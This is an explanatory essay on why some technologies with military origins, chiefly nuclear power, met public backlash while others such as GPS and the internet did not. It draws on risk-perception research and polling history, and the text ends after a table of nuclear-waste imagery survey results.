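# Why some technologies with military origins provoke public backlash and others do not

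## What counts as a military origin, and what counts as a backlash?

Many technologies in ordinary civilian use began as military projects. Phones find their location using Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites, which belong to the US armed forces. The internet grew out of ARPANET, a computer network that the US Defense Department set up in the late 1960s. Nuclear power stations developed from the programme that built the atomic bomb and from the submarine reactors that came after it.

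Few people have objected to GPS or the internet because of their military origins, but nuclear power drew mass demonstrations in several countries, some of which closed working reactors. Poison gas and drones (aircraft with no pilot on board) have also been used in war, and the public has accepted some uses of them, or of closely related products, and opposed others. Why reactions differ has become a practical question again with artificial intelligence, which armed forces and civilians now use at the same time and often buy from the same companies.

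Two academic comparisons show that public resistance to technologies with military origins varies widely. In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the economist Vernon Ruttan traced six American industries to defence money: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space. In his account, only nuclear power ran into public trouble, when worries about safety, health and the environment helped to stop its expansion in the late 1970s. *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power* (Bauer 1995) ranked three post-war technologies by the resistance they met, with nuclear power first, biotechnology second and information technology last. Yet reactors and computers both started as state projects tied to national security, reactors through the bomb and computers through missile calculations.

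### Military origin and dual use

A technology has a military origin if armed forces or defence agencies paid for its development or were its first large user. The transistor shows why both criteria are useful. Bell Laboratories, a private company's research arm, invented it in 1947. According to Ruttan, the US Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development by 1953, and defence buyers still accounted for almost 80 per cent of all semiconductor sales in 1960.

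Dual use is a different idea from military origin, and the term has legal force in export control. *Dual use export controls*, a summary on the European Union's legal database EUR-Lex, defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military ends. The EU's list covers nuclear equipment, computers, telecommunications and navigation. An item that is not on the list still needs a licence if someone intends it for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, so the requirement can depend on an item's intended use as well as on what it is.

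A technology has a military origin if it came out of military work, and it is dual-use if it now has both military and civilian uses. The microwave oven has a military origin because it grew out of radar research, but no army depends on it. Chlorine is dual-use but does not have a military origin. Textile makers bleached cloth with it from the 1780s, long before the German army released it as a gas in 1915, and it can still be used for either purpose.

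Technologies have reached civilians from war by at least three routes.

Nuclear power went from weapon to civilian product. After the bombs of 1945, the US Navy decided in 1950 to develop a light-water reactor for its first nuclear submarine. That decision led directly to the civilian plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which the Atomic Energy Commission built with a local utility. Engineers had to redesign the technology for civilian use, and the public first knew it as a bomb.

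GPS and ARPANET were defence infrastructure that the military opened to others, so civilians used the systems themselves rather than something adapted from a weapon. A hiker's GPS receiver uses the same satellites as a soldier's. University researchers were among ARPANET's builders and users from the start, and a public demonstration in Washington in October 1972 persuaded doubters in the telephone and computer industries that its method of sending messages in small packets could work commercially.

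Chlorine and pesticides went from civilian science into war and back. In the 1930s a German chemist looking for insecticides found the nerve agent tabun, and after the war farmers sprayed chemical relatives of it on their crops. Chlorine meets the test of military origin only as a war gas, because industry was the first large user of the chemical itself.

Military and civilian origins can overlap. Even the atomic bomb began in civilian science, when two chemists at an institute in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, before any army took an interest. Large drones are military aircraft, but small ones draw heavily on model aeroplanes and phone components.

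A review of Ruttan's book in Mises Wire, a site run by a libertarian institute, argues that the book's real subject is government money, and that defence matters only because American governments have found it easiest to spend heavily on research there. *Review article*, an assessment of the same book in an economics journal, finds the research too casual to support its conclusions about growth. These objections mainly weaken the economic claim. A military origin may still affect public reaction, because people may care whether a general or a health ministry paid for a technology, even if the engineering is identical. Bauer, for instance, traces the nuclear industry's habit of secrecy to its military roots. But he also describes the computer industry, which had similar roots, as more open, and by then private firms had taken it over.

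### Four signs of a backlash

A backlash is opposition strong enough to show in opinion polls, protest, refusal to buy or use, or restrictive law. Political scientists sometimes use the word more narrowly. *Conceptualising backlash politics* (Zürn and Alter, 2020) requires a backlash to aim to return to an earlier state of society, use extraordinary goals and tactics, and break into mainstream debate. That definition suits movements against international courts, for example, but it would exclude many opponents of technology, including people who want to stop a proposed plant and shoppers who quietly avoid a product.

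The wider definition can include trivial complaints, so the strength of each sign matters. Researchers measure these signs by running surveys, counting marches and marchers in newspaper reports, tracking how slowly a product spreads, and reading statutes, court rulings and referendum results. Survey answers vary with the wording of a question and with the question that came just before it.

Refusal is the hardest sign of backlash to interpret, because not buying something is good evidence of opposition only when it is a deliberate refusal. Bauer distinguishes a boycott, which has a purpose, from not buying out of ignorance or lack of opportunity, though he concedes that the effect on the seller may be much the same.

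Whether people protest against a technology also depends on whether they can refuse it individually. As Bauer points out, a household can own no computer, or use one for only a few tasks, whereas a country either has nuclear power stations or does not, and the only other choice is how many. People who object to a reactor therefore have to act through protest, the courts or elections, because they cannot opt out privately as they could with a computer. So an absence of marches is weaker evidence of public acceptance for a consumer product than for a power station.

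Protest counts reflect organisation and opportunity as well as anger, so they often disagree with other signs of backlash. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, by Koopmans and Duyvendak, compares protest in four countries after the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, using one national newspaper from each. Protest surged in West Germany but did not rise in the Netherlands, where the few rallies drew a few dozen people. Yet Dutch opinion was more hostile. In 1987 the Dutch who found the risks of nuclear energy unacceptable outnumbered those who thought it worthwhile by 27 percentage points, compared with 19 in West Germany. The German movement was already campaigning against a reprocessing plant in Bavaria, and had brought out 80,000 people less than a month before the accident. The Dutch government, with an election close, postponed its decision on new reactors,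 leaving protesters without that target.

Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that public opinion on nuclear power tends to follow policy. France built slightly more nuclear capacity than it had planned in 1974, and its small anti-nuclear majority in 1978 had become a small pro-nuclear majority by 1987. Italy and Denmark ended the period with no nuclear power, and opinion in both countries swung heavily against it. They infer that people come to see something as a problem when politics has shown that they can change it. This is plausible, but the evidence covers eight countries and two survey dates, and the Chernobyl accident happened between those dates.

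A law can stay in force after the public opinion that produced it has changed. In April 2009, the German Federal Ministry for the Environment's *FORSA survey* reported that 66 per cent of Germans wanted to keep the country's planned exit from nuclear power or speed it up. In April 2023, Clean Energy Wire's *Two thirds of Germans against shutting down last nuclear power plants* put full support for the exit at 26 per cent. The last three reactors still closed that month. Clean Energy Wire reported that one operator had already said a further extension was not technically feasible because of a lack of fuel rods, staff and safety checks. The fall in support is probably smaller than it looks, because the first poll asked about a timetable and the second about closing particular plants during an energy crisis.

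Voting rules can widen the gap further. In August 2025 Taiwan held a referendum on restarting its last nuclear plant, and 73.5 per cent voted yes. It failed because the 4.34 million yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate, about 5 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Taiwan's nuclear referendum falls short*. On 28 November 2026 a broader question, on ending the government's "nuclear-free homeland" policy, passed with about 62 per cent in preliminary results, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). That vote coincided with local elections, and turnout more than doubled, to 62.8 per cent. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) notes that the measure names no reactor and sets no restart date. The legal outcome in 2025 suggested public opposition to nuclear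 power, even though most of the minority who voted supported the restart.

### Publics and foreign governments

Governments also object to technologies, often for reasons their citizens do not share. GPS is the clearest case. Nextgov's *EU to launch homegrown satellite navigation system* (1999) quotes a European Commission official who called GPS "a military solution and system" that would not give Europe the service it needed. A Commission paper from the same year, summarised on EUR-Lex, treated dependence on GPS as a strategic problem because Europe did not control it. Europe responded by building Galileo, a satellite system under civilian control. The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives independence as the chief reason for building it.

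None of this was a public backlash. European officials objected to American control of satellite navigation, but they wanted more of the technology itself. In its own summary, the Commission describes GPS as dominating the market, and the planners meant Galileo to work with existing GPS receivers. Bauer groups government resistance to foreign dominance with popular resistance, which makes sense for a study of everything that can slow a technology down. Explaining why publics turn against some technologies requires separating the two, because otherwise GPS would look far more controversial than it has been.

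### The five cases

| Technology | Early military use | Early civilian use | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Atomic bombs, 1945 | Power stations, mid-1950s | Mass protest and closures in some countries, acceptance in others |
| War chemicals | Chlorine gas at Ypres, 1915 | Bleaching, 1780s; related pesticides, 1940s | Revulsion at the weapons, daily use of chlorine, disputes over pesticides |
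| GPS | Test satellites, 1978; Gulf War, 1991 | Surveying and aviation, 1980s | Very little opposition |
| Internet | ARPANET, 1969 | University research from the start; general public, 1990s | Little opposition to the network, some to particular uses |
| Drones | Reconnaissance, 1960s; missile strikes, 2001 | Crop spraying in Japan, about 1990; consumer models, 2010s | Depends on the use and the country |

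The reactions in the last column can change. Bauer estimated that public controversy in Europe began about 20 years after the first commercial use of nuclear energy and 12 to 15 years after that of information technology, so a lack of controversy in a technology's first decade is little evidence that none will come. Hostility can also fade, as the German and Taiwanese votes and polls show.

### What five cases can and cannot show

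These five cases are not a random sample, because they are well known for the public's reaction or its striking absence. This limits what anyone can infer from them.

Barbara Geddes, a political scientist, showed the danger with an example from economics. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid growth studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, saw that all five governments tightly controlled labour, and concluded that such control helps an economy grow. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) scored developing countries in general on how far they repressed labour, compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982, and found no relationship. Many slow-growing countries also repressed labour, but the earlier studies had left them out.

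Someone who studied only reactors, poison gas and armed drones would make the same mistake, concluding that war causes backlash because all three have a link to war and have met opposition. The comparison also needs GPS and the internet, which have military origins but did not meet the same opposition. Geddes considers it better to choose cases from both ends of the outcome than from one, and doing so allows some firm conclusions. GPS disproves the claim that a military origin always produces a backlash. A backlash does not require a military origin either, since biotechnology, which Bauer placed in the middle of his ranking, developed in small firms linked to universities.

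We cannot tell from five cases how often military technologies meet opposition. Ruttan's list, with one troubled industry out of six, doesn't show this either, because he picked technologies that had transformed the American economy, which excludes any that public hostility killed early. Choosing cases at random would not solve the problem in so small a study. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case selection techniques in case study research*, warn that very small random samples have serious problems of their own. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on bias in qualitative research, stresses that the right comparison group is also open to argument. For example, GPS looks unusual beside other feared or contested technologies but ordinary beside the jet airliner and the transistor.

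It is also hard to separate one cause from another with only five cases. According to Bauer, nuclear power differs from information technology in the choices it offers, the kind of harm it threatens, its cost, its ties to the state, its secrecy and its public image. Because all these differences would make a backlash against nuclear power more likely, comparing the two technologies cannot show which differences explain the public's reaction.

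Comparisons within each case are more useful. West Germans and the Dutch faced the same accident in the same spring. Chlorine is used to treat drinking water and has been used as a poison gas in war, and a drone can carry a parcel or a missile. In each comparison, the technology has the same history but the reactions differ, so something else must explain the difference.

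## How do people judge whether a technology is dangerous?

In the 1970s, engineers and regulators argued about how much risk society should accept from technologies such as nuclear power. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring the answer from economic data, which would show the trade-offs between risk and benefit that society already accepted. A group of psychologists in Oregon asked people directly instead. Their work became the best-known account of why some technologies frighten people more than would be expected from their death tolls. It can also explain a backlash without reference to military origin.

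### Rating hazards

In *How safe is safe enough*, Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) gave 76 people a list of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, pesticides, X-rays, handguns and swimming. The participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Some judged the risk of dying from each item and others judged its benefits to society. Both groups ranked the items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky as the lowest got 20. They then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be.

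Finally, everyone rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well scientists understand it
- whether skill or care can prevent harm
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
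- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

These ratings overlap. Hazards that people dread also tend to be ones they think fatal, and hazards that puzzle scientists also puzzle the people exposed. Factor analysis is a statistical method for replacing many overlapping ratings with a few underlying ones. The researchers first average the ratings for each hazard across all participants, then calculate how strongly each quality correlates with every other. The method then looks for two scores per hazard, uncorrelated with each other, that best reproduce the original ratings:

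rating of hazard *i* on quality *j* ≈ (*a<sub>j</sub>* × *U<sub>i</sub>*) + (*b<sub>j</sub>* × *D<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *U<sub>i</sub>* and *D<sub>i</sub>* are the hazard's two scores, and the loadings *a<sub>j</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>* measure how closely each quality follows each score. The share of the variation that a factor explains is the average of its nine squared loadings.

Researchers now call the two scores dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is high when a hazard feels catastrophic, uncontrollable, fatal and imposed. Unknown risk is high when it feels new, invisible, delayed in its effects and poorly understood.

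The two factors have lasted, although the ratings that make up each one have shifted. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The order of the 30 items by perceived risk was much the same as in 1978, with a correlation of 0.83. Two factors again explained most of the variation, 47 per cent for unknown risk and 37 per cent for dread risk, compared with 59 and 21 per cent in 1978. The ratings for dread and catastrophe had contributed about equally to both factors in 1978, but by 2013 they clearly belonged to dread risk, as did lack of control.

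### Fallout, reactors, pesticides and X-rays

The 2013 ratings show how differently people see three technologies that can all cause cancer or poisoning years after exposure.

| Quality, rated 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Pesticides | X-rays | Average of 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills many people at once | 5.97 | 3.81 | 2.01 | 3.19 |
| Dreaded | 5.28 | 3.67 | 2.49 | 2.84 |
| Likely to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.19 | 3.19 | 4.16 |
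| Involuntary | 5.08 | 4.57 | 3.86 | 2.85 |
| Controllable by the person exposed | 2.19 | 3.30 | 3.52 | 4.32 |
| Harm is delayed | 4.39 | 5.23 | 5.74 | 3.59 |
| Unknown to the people exposed | 3.59 | 4.41 | 3.89 | 2.99 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, but nuclear power had the highest dread rating of the 30 items on the list, while X-rays were below average. People thought X-rays were the least likely of the 30 to kill many people at once. Pesticides fell between the two on dread and were the least understood by the people exposed to them.

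*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) found a similar pattern in a larger survey that included nuclear weapons. It mapped 81 hazards using ratings of 18 qualities. Fallout from nuclear weapons was high on both dread and unknown risk, as were reactor accidents and radioactive waste. Pesticides were also high on both, but less dreaded. Diagnostic X-rays were on the low-dread side, though people still thought their risks fairly unfamiliar.

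Two hazards are close together on the map when people give them similar ratings. Reactors are close to fallout, but that does not show that people associate power stations with bombs, because a reactor accident would seem catastrophic, invisible and uncontrollable even to someone who had never heard of Hiroshima.

Slovic also compared how four groups ranked the original 30 items from most to least risky. League of Women Voters members and college students both put nuclear power first. Members of the Active Club, a business and community-service group, put it eighth, and a panel of risk experts put it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, higher than the League members, who ranked them 22nd.

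The experts' rankings of risk followed estimates of how many people each hazard killed in a year. Lay people could estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked, but their judgements of risk depended more on other qualities, such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. Experts and lay people therefore disagreed partly about what "risk" means, and better information about death rates would not necessarily resolve that disagreement.

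People also take probability into account. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a 2021 review for the European Food Safety Authority, cites evidence that people are not seriously concerned about a one-in-a-million annual chance of death, but most find a one-in-a-thousand chance unacceptable.

People can become more familiar with a technology and still dread it. In 1978 nuclear power was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of 30 on unknown risk, but it was still extreme on dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber also found that, when two hazards were equally dreaded, people judged the better known one riskier. This may be because the list included smoking and handguns, whose dangers are well known, but it counts against the common idea that people mainly fear what they do not understand.

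High dread is not enough to cause a backlash. Commercial aviation came second on the dread factor in 2013. Aircraft are also one of the six industries that Ruttan traced to defence money, but he found public trouble only with nuclear power. People rated flying as far more voluntary than nuclear power (2.88 against 5.08 on the involuntary scale), which fits Bauer's point that people protest against what they cannot individually refuse.

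### Good and bad feelings

In daily life, risky things are often useful, because people rarely tolerate something that is both dangerous and useless. But people who think a technology is risky usually also think it brings little benefit. Psychologists explain this by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their general good or bad feeling about it.

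People who see a technology as riskier tend to see it as less beneficial, but average ratings can hide this pattern. Fischhoff and colleagues found little relationship between the average risk and average benefit of their 30 items, and the 2013 repeat of their study found no significant one. Frank (2022), in *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link*, had the same people rate both. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.62 for Covid-19 vaccines and −0.46 for handguns. Averaging the ratings of people who like vaccines with those of people who fear them can hide this relationship. The relationship can still appear in averages, since Frank also found a correlation of −0.63 across items when one group rated the risks and another rated the benefits.

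A correlation between how risky and how beneficial people think a technology is does not show that changing one judgement changes the other. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues tested this in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022) by repeating an experiment from 2000 on a larger scale. They asked 1,552 people in the United States and Britain to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. Each person then read short texts that made either the risks or the benefits sound high or low, and rated everything again.

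Texts that stressed a technology's high risk lowered ratings of its benefit by about one point on average, although they gave no information about benefits. Texts that stressed low risk raised benefit ratings by 0.74 points, and texts that stressed high benefit lowered risk ratings by 0.62 points. Texts that played down the benefits did not raise perceived risk.

Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment proved that feelings cause the effect, since people could have reached the same ratings by reasoning. If feelings are the cause, people who first met a technology as a weapon could carry a bad feeling into their judgements of its civilian benefits. The experiments didn't test this, because the texts described risks and benefits but not where the technology came from.

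### How a hazard becomes a public issue

Ratings describe what individuals think, but a backlash also needs news coverage, organisations and officials. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to connect individual judgements with these social factors. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory, where a transmitter can strengthen or weaken a signal while relaying it.

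In the social amplification of risk framework, an event such as an accident or a leaked report produces information that passes through "stations" such as scientists, regulators, journalists, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on a changed message. People then respond by protesting, boycotting or demanding new rules. These responses have further effects, including lost sales, tighter regulation and lower acceptance of other technologies.

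Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They expected that the radiation it released would probably kill nobody. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation, led reactors worldwide to operate less and increased opposition to nuclear power. They suggest that it may also have increased concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering, but they give no measurements of this.

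The process can also weaken a signal. Kasperson and colleagues name indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that got little public attention. The filtering can begin inside a government agency. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency studied ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. Amid public worry about food and groundwater, the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about tainted food and water from the start, but not about exposure through the air.

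The idea of social amplification of risk fits the West German protests after Chernobyl, where the existing anti-nuclear movement strongly amplified public concern. But it can be made to fit almost any outcome in hindsight. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it could predict which risks would become controversial. The metaphor also suggests a true level of risk that society then exaggerates or plays down, but they deny that any such level exists.

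### Stigma

One lasting effect of amplification is stigma, a mark of danger or wrongness that makes people avoid a product, place or technology regardless of its measured risk. Making a product safer can lower its perceived risk, but stigma is harder to remove because people who avoid the product may not look at evidence about its safety.

A 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia shows how far stigma from radiation can spread. Scavengers took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and the caesium inside killed four people. Sales of farm produce from the surrounding state then fell sharply, although the produce was not radioactive. The machine was medical, so radiation can carry stigma without a link to weapons.

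Stigma can also affect how people interpret new information. Efendic and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin in which people judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power because of their existing feelings about it. If people interpret the same facts differently depending on the technology's name, publishing more safety data will have less effect than its publishers expect.

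### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

Most people cannot inspect a reactor or a chemical plant, so they rely on the people who run it. Slovic argued in 1993 that this trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 college students how much each of 45 imagined news stories about a local nuclear plant would change their trust in its management. Stories that reduced trust had a stronger effect than stories that increased it.

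Several things could make trust easier to lose than to gain. A cover-up makes the news, while another year without an accident does not. A single lie is also strong evidence that managers are dishonest, but a clean record could mean either that they are honest or that nobody has caught them. And people who distrust a company tend to avoid it, so they rarely see anything that would change their minds. But the students were predicting their reactions to headlines, which is weaker evidence than a measured change in trust.

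Researchers also disagree about how much trust matters. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, argues that its importance depends partly on which form of trust people rely on in a given situation. Trusting an engineer's competence, for example, is different from believing that a company shares your values.

A military origin could affect how people judge a technology even if they never think about the bomb, and one of the clearest ways is through trust. If Bauer is right that the nuclear industry's secrecy came from its military roots, those roots made every concealed fault more damaging to public trust once it came out.

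### What the ratings leave out

The most serious criticism is that averages hide differences between people, so factor analysis of average ratings describes how hazards differ but may not describe how any one person thinks. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, asked 382 people about 24 activities, including new concerns such as fake news on the internet. Dread risk and unknown risk appeared clearly in the averages but had only modest support in individual answers.

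The two-factor pattern also weakens when the list of hazards grows. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) used ratings of 1,004 risks from several thousand people. The nine qualities together predicted about 82 per cent of the variation in average perceived risk, so the original researchers had chosen good questions. But most of the explanatory power came from a single factor, close to dread, and the second factor explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Some of the ratings expected to belong to unknown risk were as closely tied to the dread factor. *Credible Threat*, a 2020 study of the coronavirus pandemic and climate change, found one factor that combined dread with moral judgement and no clear pattern in the remaining questions. Dread therefore has much stronger support than unknown risk.

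The original method largely missed that moral element. The 1978 participants judged the risk of dying, and none of the nine scales covered whether a technology was wrong, who controlled it or what it was for. The scales therefore barely capture objections to GPS because it allows tracking, or to drones because of whom they kill.

Anthropologists object that the psychologists treat risk as a matter for individual minds. According to the cultural theory of risk, which Mary Douglas developed with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, people worry about the dangers that threaten their group's way of life. People who value equality should therefore distrust large, centralised technologies more than people who value authority. Researchers have tried to test this with a scheme that sorts people by how strongly they belong to a group and how tightly rules bind them. *Cultural Theory and Risk*,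 a review of the field, argues that researchers gave the scheme too much attention and misread it. That may be fair, but it leaves the theory hard to test. Koopmans and Duyvendak's comparison of countries suggests that politics matters as well. A reactor's qualities cannot explain why opinion about reactors moved in opposite directions in France and Italy.

Risk ratings also don't reliably predict what people will do or demand. *Risk Perception* (Siegrist and Árvai, 2020), a review of 40 years of research, concludes that perceived risk matters for behaviour. But people who rate a hazard as risky don't always want it made safer. In 1978, people tended to want larger reductions in risk for hazards they thought riskier, with a correlation of at least 0.66. In 2013, the correlation was no higher than 0.25. Handguns had the highest risk score, yet participants on average thought the present level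 of risk from them acceptable. Cars scored much lower, but participants wanted the risk from them to be five to eight times smaller. The handgun figure may be another product of averaging, since answers from people who want far stricter control and people who want less can cancel out.

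## Did the bomb turn people against nuclear power?

Nuclear power gives the strongest support to the idea that a military origin causes a backlash. People first knew the technology as a bomb, and in the 2013 risk ratings they dreaded it more than anything else on the list. But in American polls, most people supported nuclear power until the late 1970s. Opinion then turned against it, and since about 2020 a majority has supported it again. If the bomb explained the dread, opposition should have been strongest earlier, when memories of Hiroshima were fresh.

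The bomb affected opinion because it gave people a picture of nuclear disaster and because the agency that promoted reactors also made weapons, but it does not explain well why opposition arose when it did.

### From Hiroshima to the test ban

Most Americans approved when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. People feared atomic catastrophe before the bomb existed. A 1991 article in the International Atomic Energy Agency's Bulletin traces images of exploding planets to 1901, when Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy discovered that radioactivity turns one element into another.

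In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower tried to get the public to associate atomic energy with peaceful uses as well as weapons. In a speech to the United Nations, now known as Atoms for Peace, he proposed that governments give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The following year Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, and the Shippingport nuclear power plant started up in December 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted these civilian uses, also built the country's nuclear weapons.

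Weapons tests soon made it harder to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy. In March 1954 a test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific spread radioactive dust over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists later found that American milk contained strontium-90, a product of the explosions that builds up in bone. Volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth to be tested for it. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, founded in 1957, campaigned to stop the tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to end them everywhere except underground.

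These campaigners mainly opposed weapons, but reactors also produce strontium-90, so their warnings could apply to power stations. In 1963 opponents of a planned plant at Bodega Head, on the Californian coast, borrowed directly from the fallout campaign and released about 1,500 balloons to show where its radioactive pollution might drift. But the decisive problem was earthquakes. The company gave up the site the next year, after government reviewers questioned building a reactor so close to the San Andreas fault.

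### Majority support before the accidents

The fallout scare did not produce national opposition to reactors. *Nuclear Cognition* (de Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022) reviews about 50 years of research on American opinion for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power. It reports that 70 to 80 per cent of Americans supported nuclear energy in surveys before 1977–78. Support fell below 40 per cent in some surveys in the mid-to-late 1980s and recovered to about half in the early 1990s. In 2019, Gallup and Pew both found Americans split, with 49 per cent on each side.

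The early figure may be too high. For the mid-1970s, de Kirby and Nordhaus also cite support of 65 per cent among men and 46 per cent among women, which would put overall support at about 55 per cent. Surveys on nuclear power often get many "don't know" answers, and support is higher when the question mentions generating electricity. But even 55 per cent is a majority, 30 years after Hiroshima and little more than a decade after the fallout campaigns.

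In 1976 seven states voted on proposals to restrict nuclear plants, and all seven rejected them, California by about two to one. But the movement against reactors was growing, and in 1977 police arrested about 1,400 people who had occupied the site of a plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire.

The bomb may have left a fear that lay dormant until something triggered it. If so, we would expect people who grew up with that fear to be the most hostile to nuclear power. De Kirby and Nordhaus report that Americans over 65 have tended to be more supportive than younger people, although the gap is small and one recent survey found almost no difference. Age is a weak test because older Americans are also more likely to be Republicans, who support nuclear power more. Still, these findings give no sign that a 1950s childhood left people opposed to reactors.

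Polls in the 1970s found that many Americans thought a nuclear power station could explode like an atomic bomb. A reactor cannot produce a nuclear blast, though it can suffer a steam or hydrogen explosion that scatters radioactive material, as happened at Chernobyl. Fuel in an ordinary American reactor contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily, whereas weapons designers generally want about 90 per cent. This mistaken belief is clear evidence that people connected reactors with bombs, but it was also common while majorities supported building reactors, so it did not reliably turn people into opponents.

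### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The usual alternative explanation is that accidents turned people against nuclear power. Support fell after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and again after a reactor exploded and burned at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986.

According to de Kirby and Nordhaus, public support for nuclear power fell by 10 to 20 points in the decade before the Three Mile Island accident. Support was also declining before the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. The accidents therefore seem to have added to an existing decline.

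The evidence that Chernobyl increased American opposition to nuclear power is especially weak. Gallup found that 45 per cent of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their own area in 1976, 60 per cent in 1979 and 73 per cent two months after Chernobyl. A Gallup article linked the last rise to the accident, but the last two polls were seven years apart, so opposition could have risen at any time between them. De Kirby and Nordhaus point out that support fell more in the few years before Chernobyl than after it, and that some polls showed it rising in the six months after the accident. They also cite a historical analysis in which the change after Chernobyl was indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuation.

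Three Mile Island had a larger effect, which makes sense because it happened in Pennsylvania while American utilities were building dozens of reactors. Cross-country studies have found that an accident abroad changes opinion more in nearby countries and in those with more plants under construction, where more people may soon live beside a reactor.

Energy prices explain part of the remaining variation in support. The political scientist Eric Smith found that, after allowing for Three Mile Island, Americans were more willing to build nuclear plants when inflation and petrol prices were high. Kuhika Gupta and colleagues later analysed nearly half a century of polls and estimated that worries about energy security explained about as much of the variation in support as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima combined. Cheap oil is consistent with the low support of the mid-1980s but not with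 the start of the decline, because support kept falling when oil prices jumped in 1979.

De Kirby and Nordhaus attribute the decline in support for nuclear power to politics. In their account, politically engaged Americans began to divide over nuclear power in the 1960s, as part of a wider argument about authority and equality. People who distrusted large companies and official experts turned against it, and less engaged people later followed their lead. That would explain why the decline began before any famous accident. Breakthrough has an interest in this account, which implies that better advocates could win the public back, but the account agrees with Koopmans and Duyvendak's finding that opinion in Europe tended to follow policy.

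### What people picture

If the bomb shaped how people imagine nuclear technology, it should appear in what they say when someone mentions the technology. *What Comes to Mind When You Hear the Words "Nuclear Waste Repository"?* (Slovic, Layman and Flynn, 1990) is the largest attempt to find out. Between April 1988 and January 1990, interviewers telephoned 3,334 people in Nevada, southern California, the Phoenix area and nationwide. The federal government had chosen Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for burying the country's most dangerous nuclear waste.

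Interviewers asked people for the first thought or image that came to mind when they heard "underground nuclear waste repository" ("storage facility" in Phoenix), then the next, up to six. Each person rated their own answers from very negative to very positive. The researchers sorted the 10,000 images into 13 broad categories and 92 narrower ones.

More than 56 per cent of the images fell into two negative categories. The most common answers were "dangerous", "danger", "death" and "pollution". Only 1 per cent were in the positive category, and few people mentioned electricity at all. The images also predicted how people said they would vote. More than 90 per cent of the Nevadans whose first image was very negative said they would vote against the repository.

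In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman traced this revulsion largely to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They quoted an earlier writer's remark that nuclear energy was "conceived in secrecy, born in war". They also cited a study in which people's images of nuclear war resembled the waste repository images, and another in which people described a "typical reactor accident" much like the aftermath of a nuclear war. Slovic and others had found that even before Three Mile Island, people expected reactor accidents to be immense disasters.

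The word counts support this argument much less than the researchers' conclusion suggests. Only 232 of the 10,000 images concerned war, annihilation, weapons or the military. Half of those came from Phoenix, where interviewers also asked about a nuclear test site. Nevadans gave the fewest, about 1 per cent of their images, even though the government tested its weapons in their state.

| Survey | People | Images | Images of war, weapons or the military |
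|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 906 | 2,448 | 27 (1.1%) |
| Southern California | 801 | 2,496 | 38 (1.5%) |
| National | 825 | 2,424 | 50 (2.1%) |
| Phoenix | 802 | 2,632 | 116 (4.4%) |

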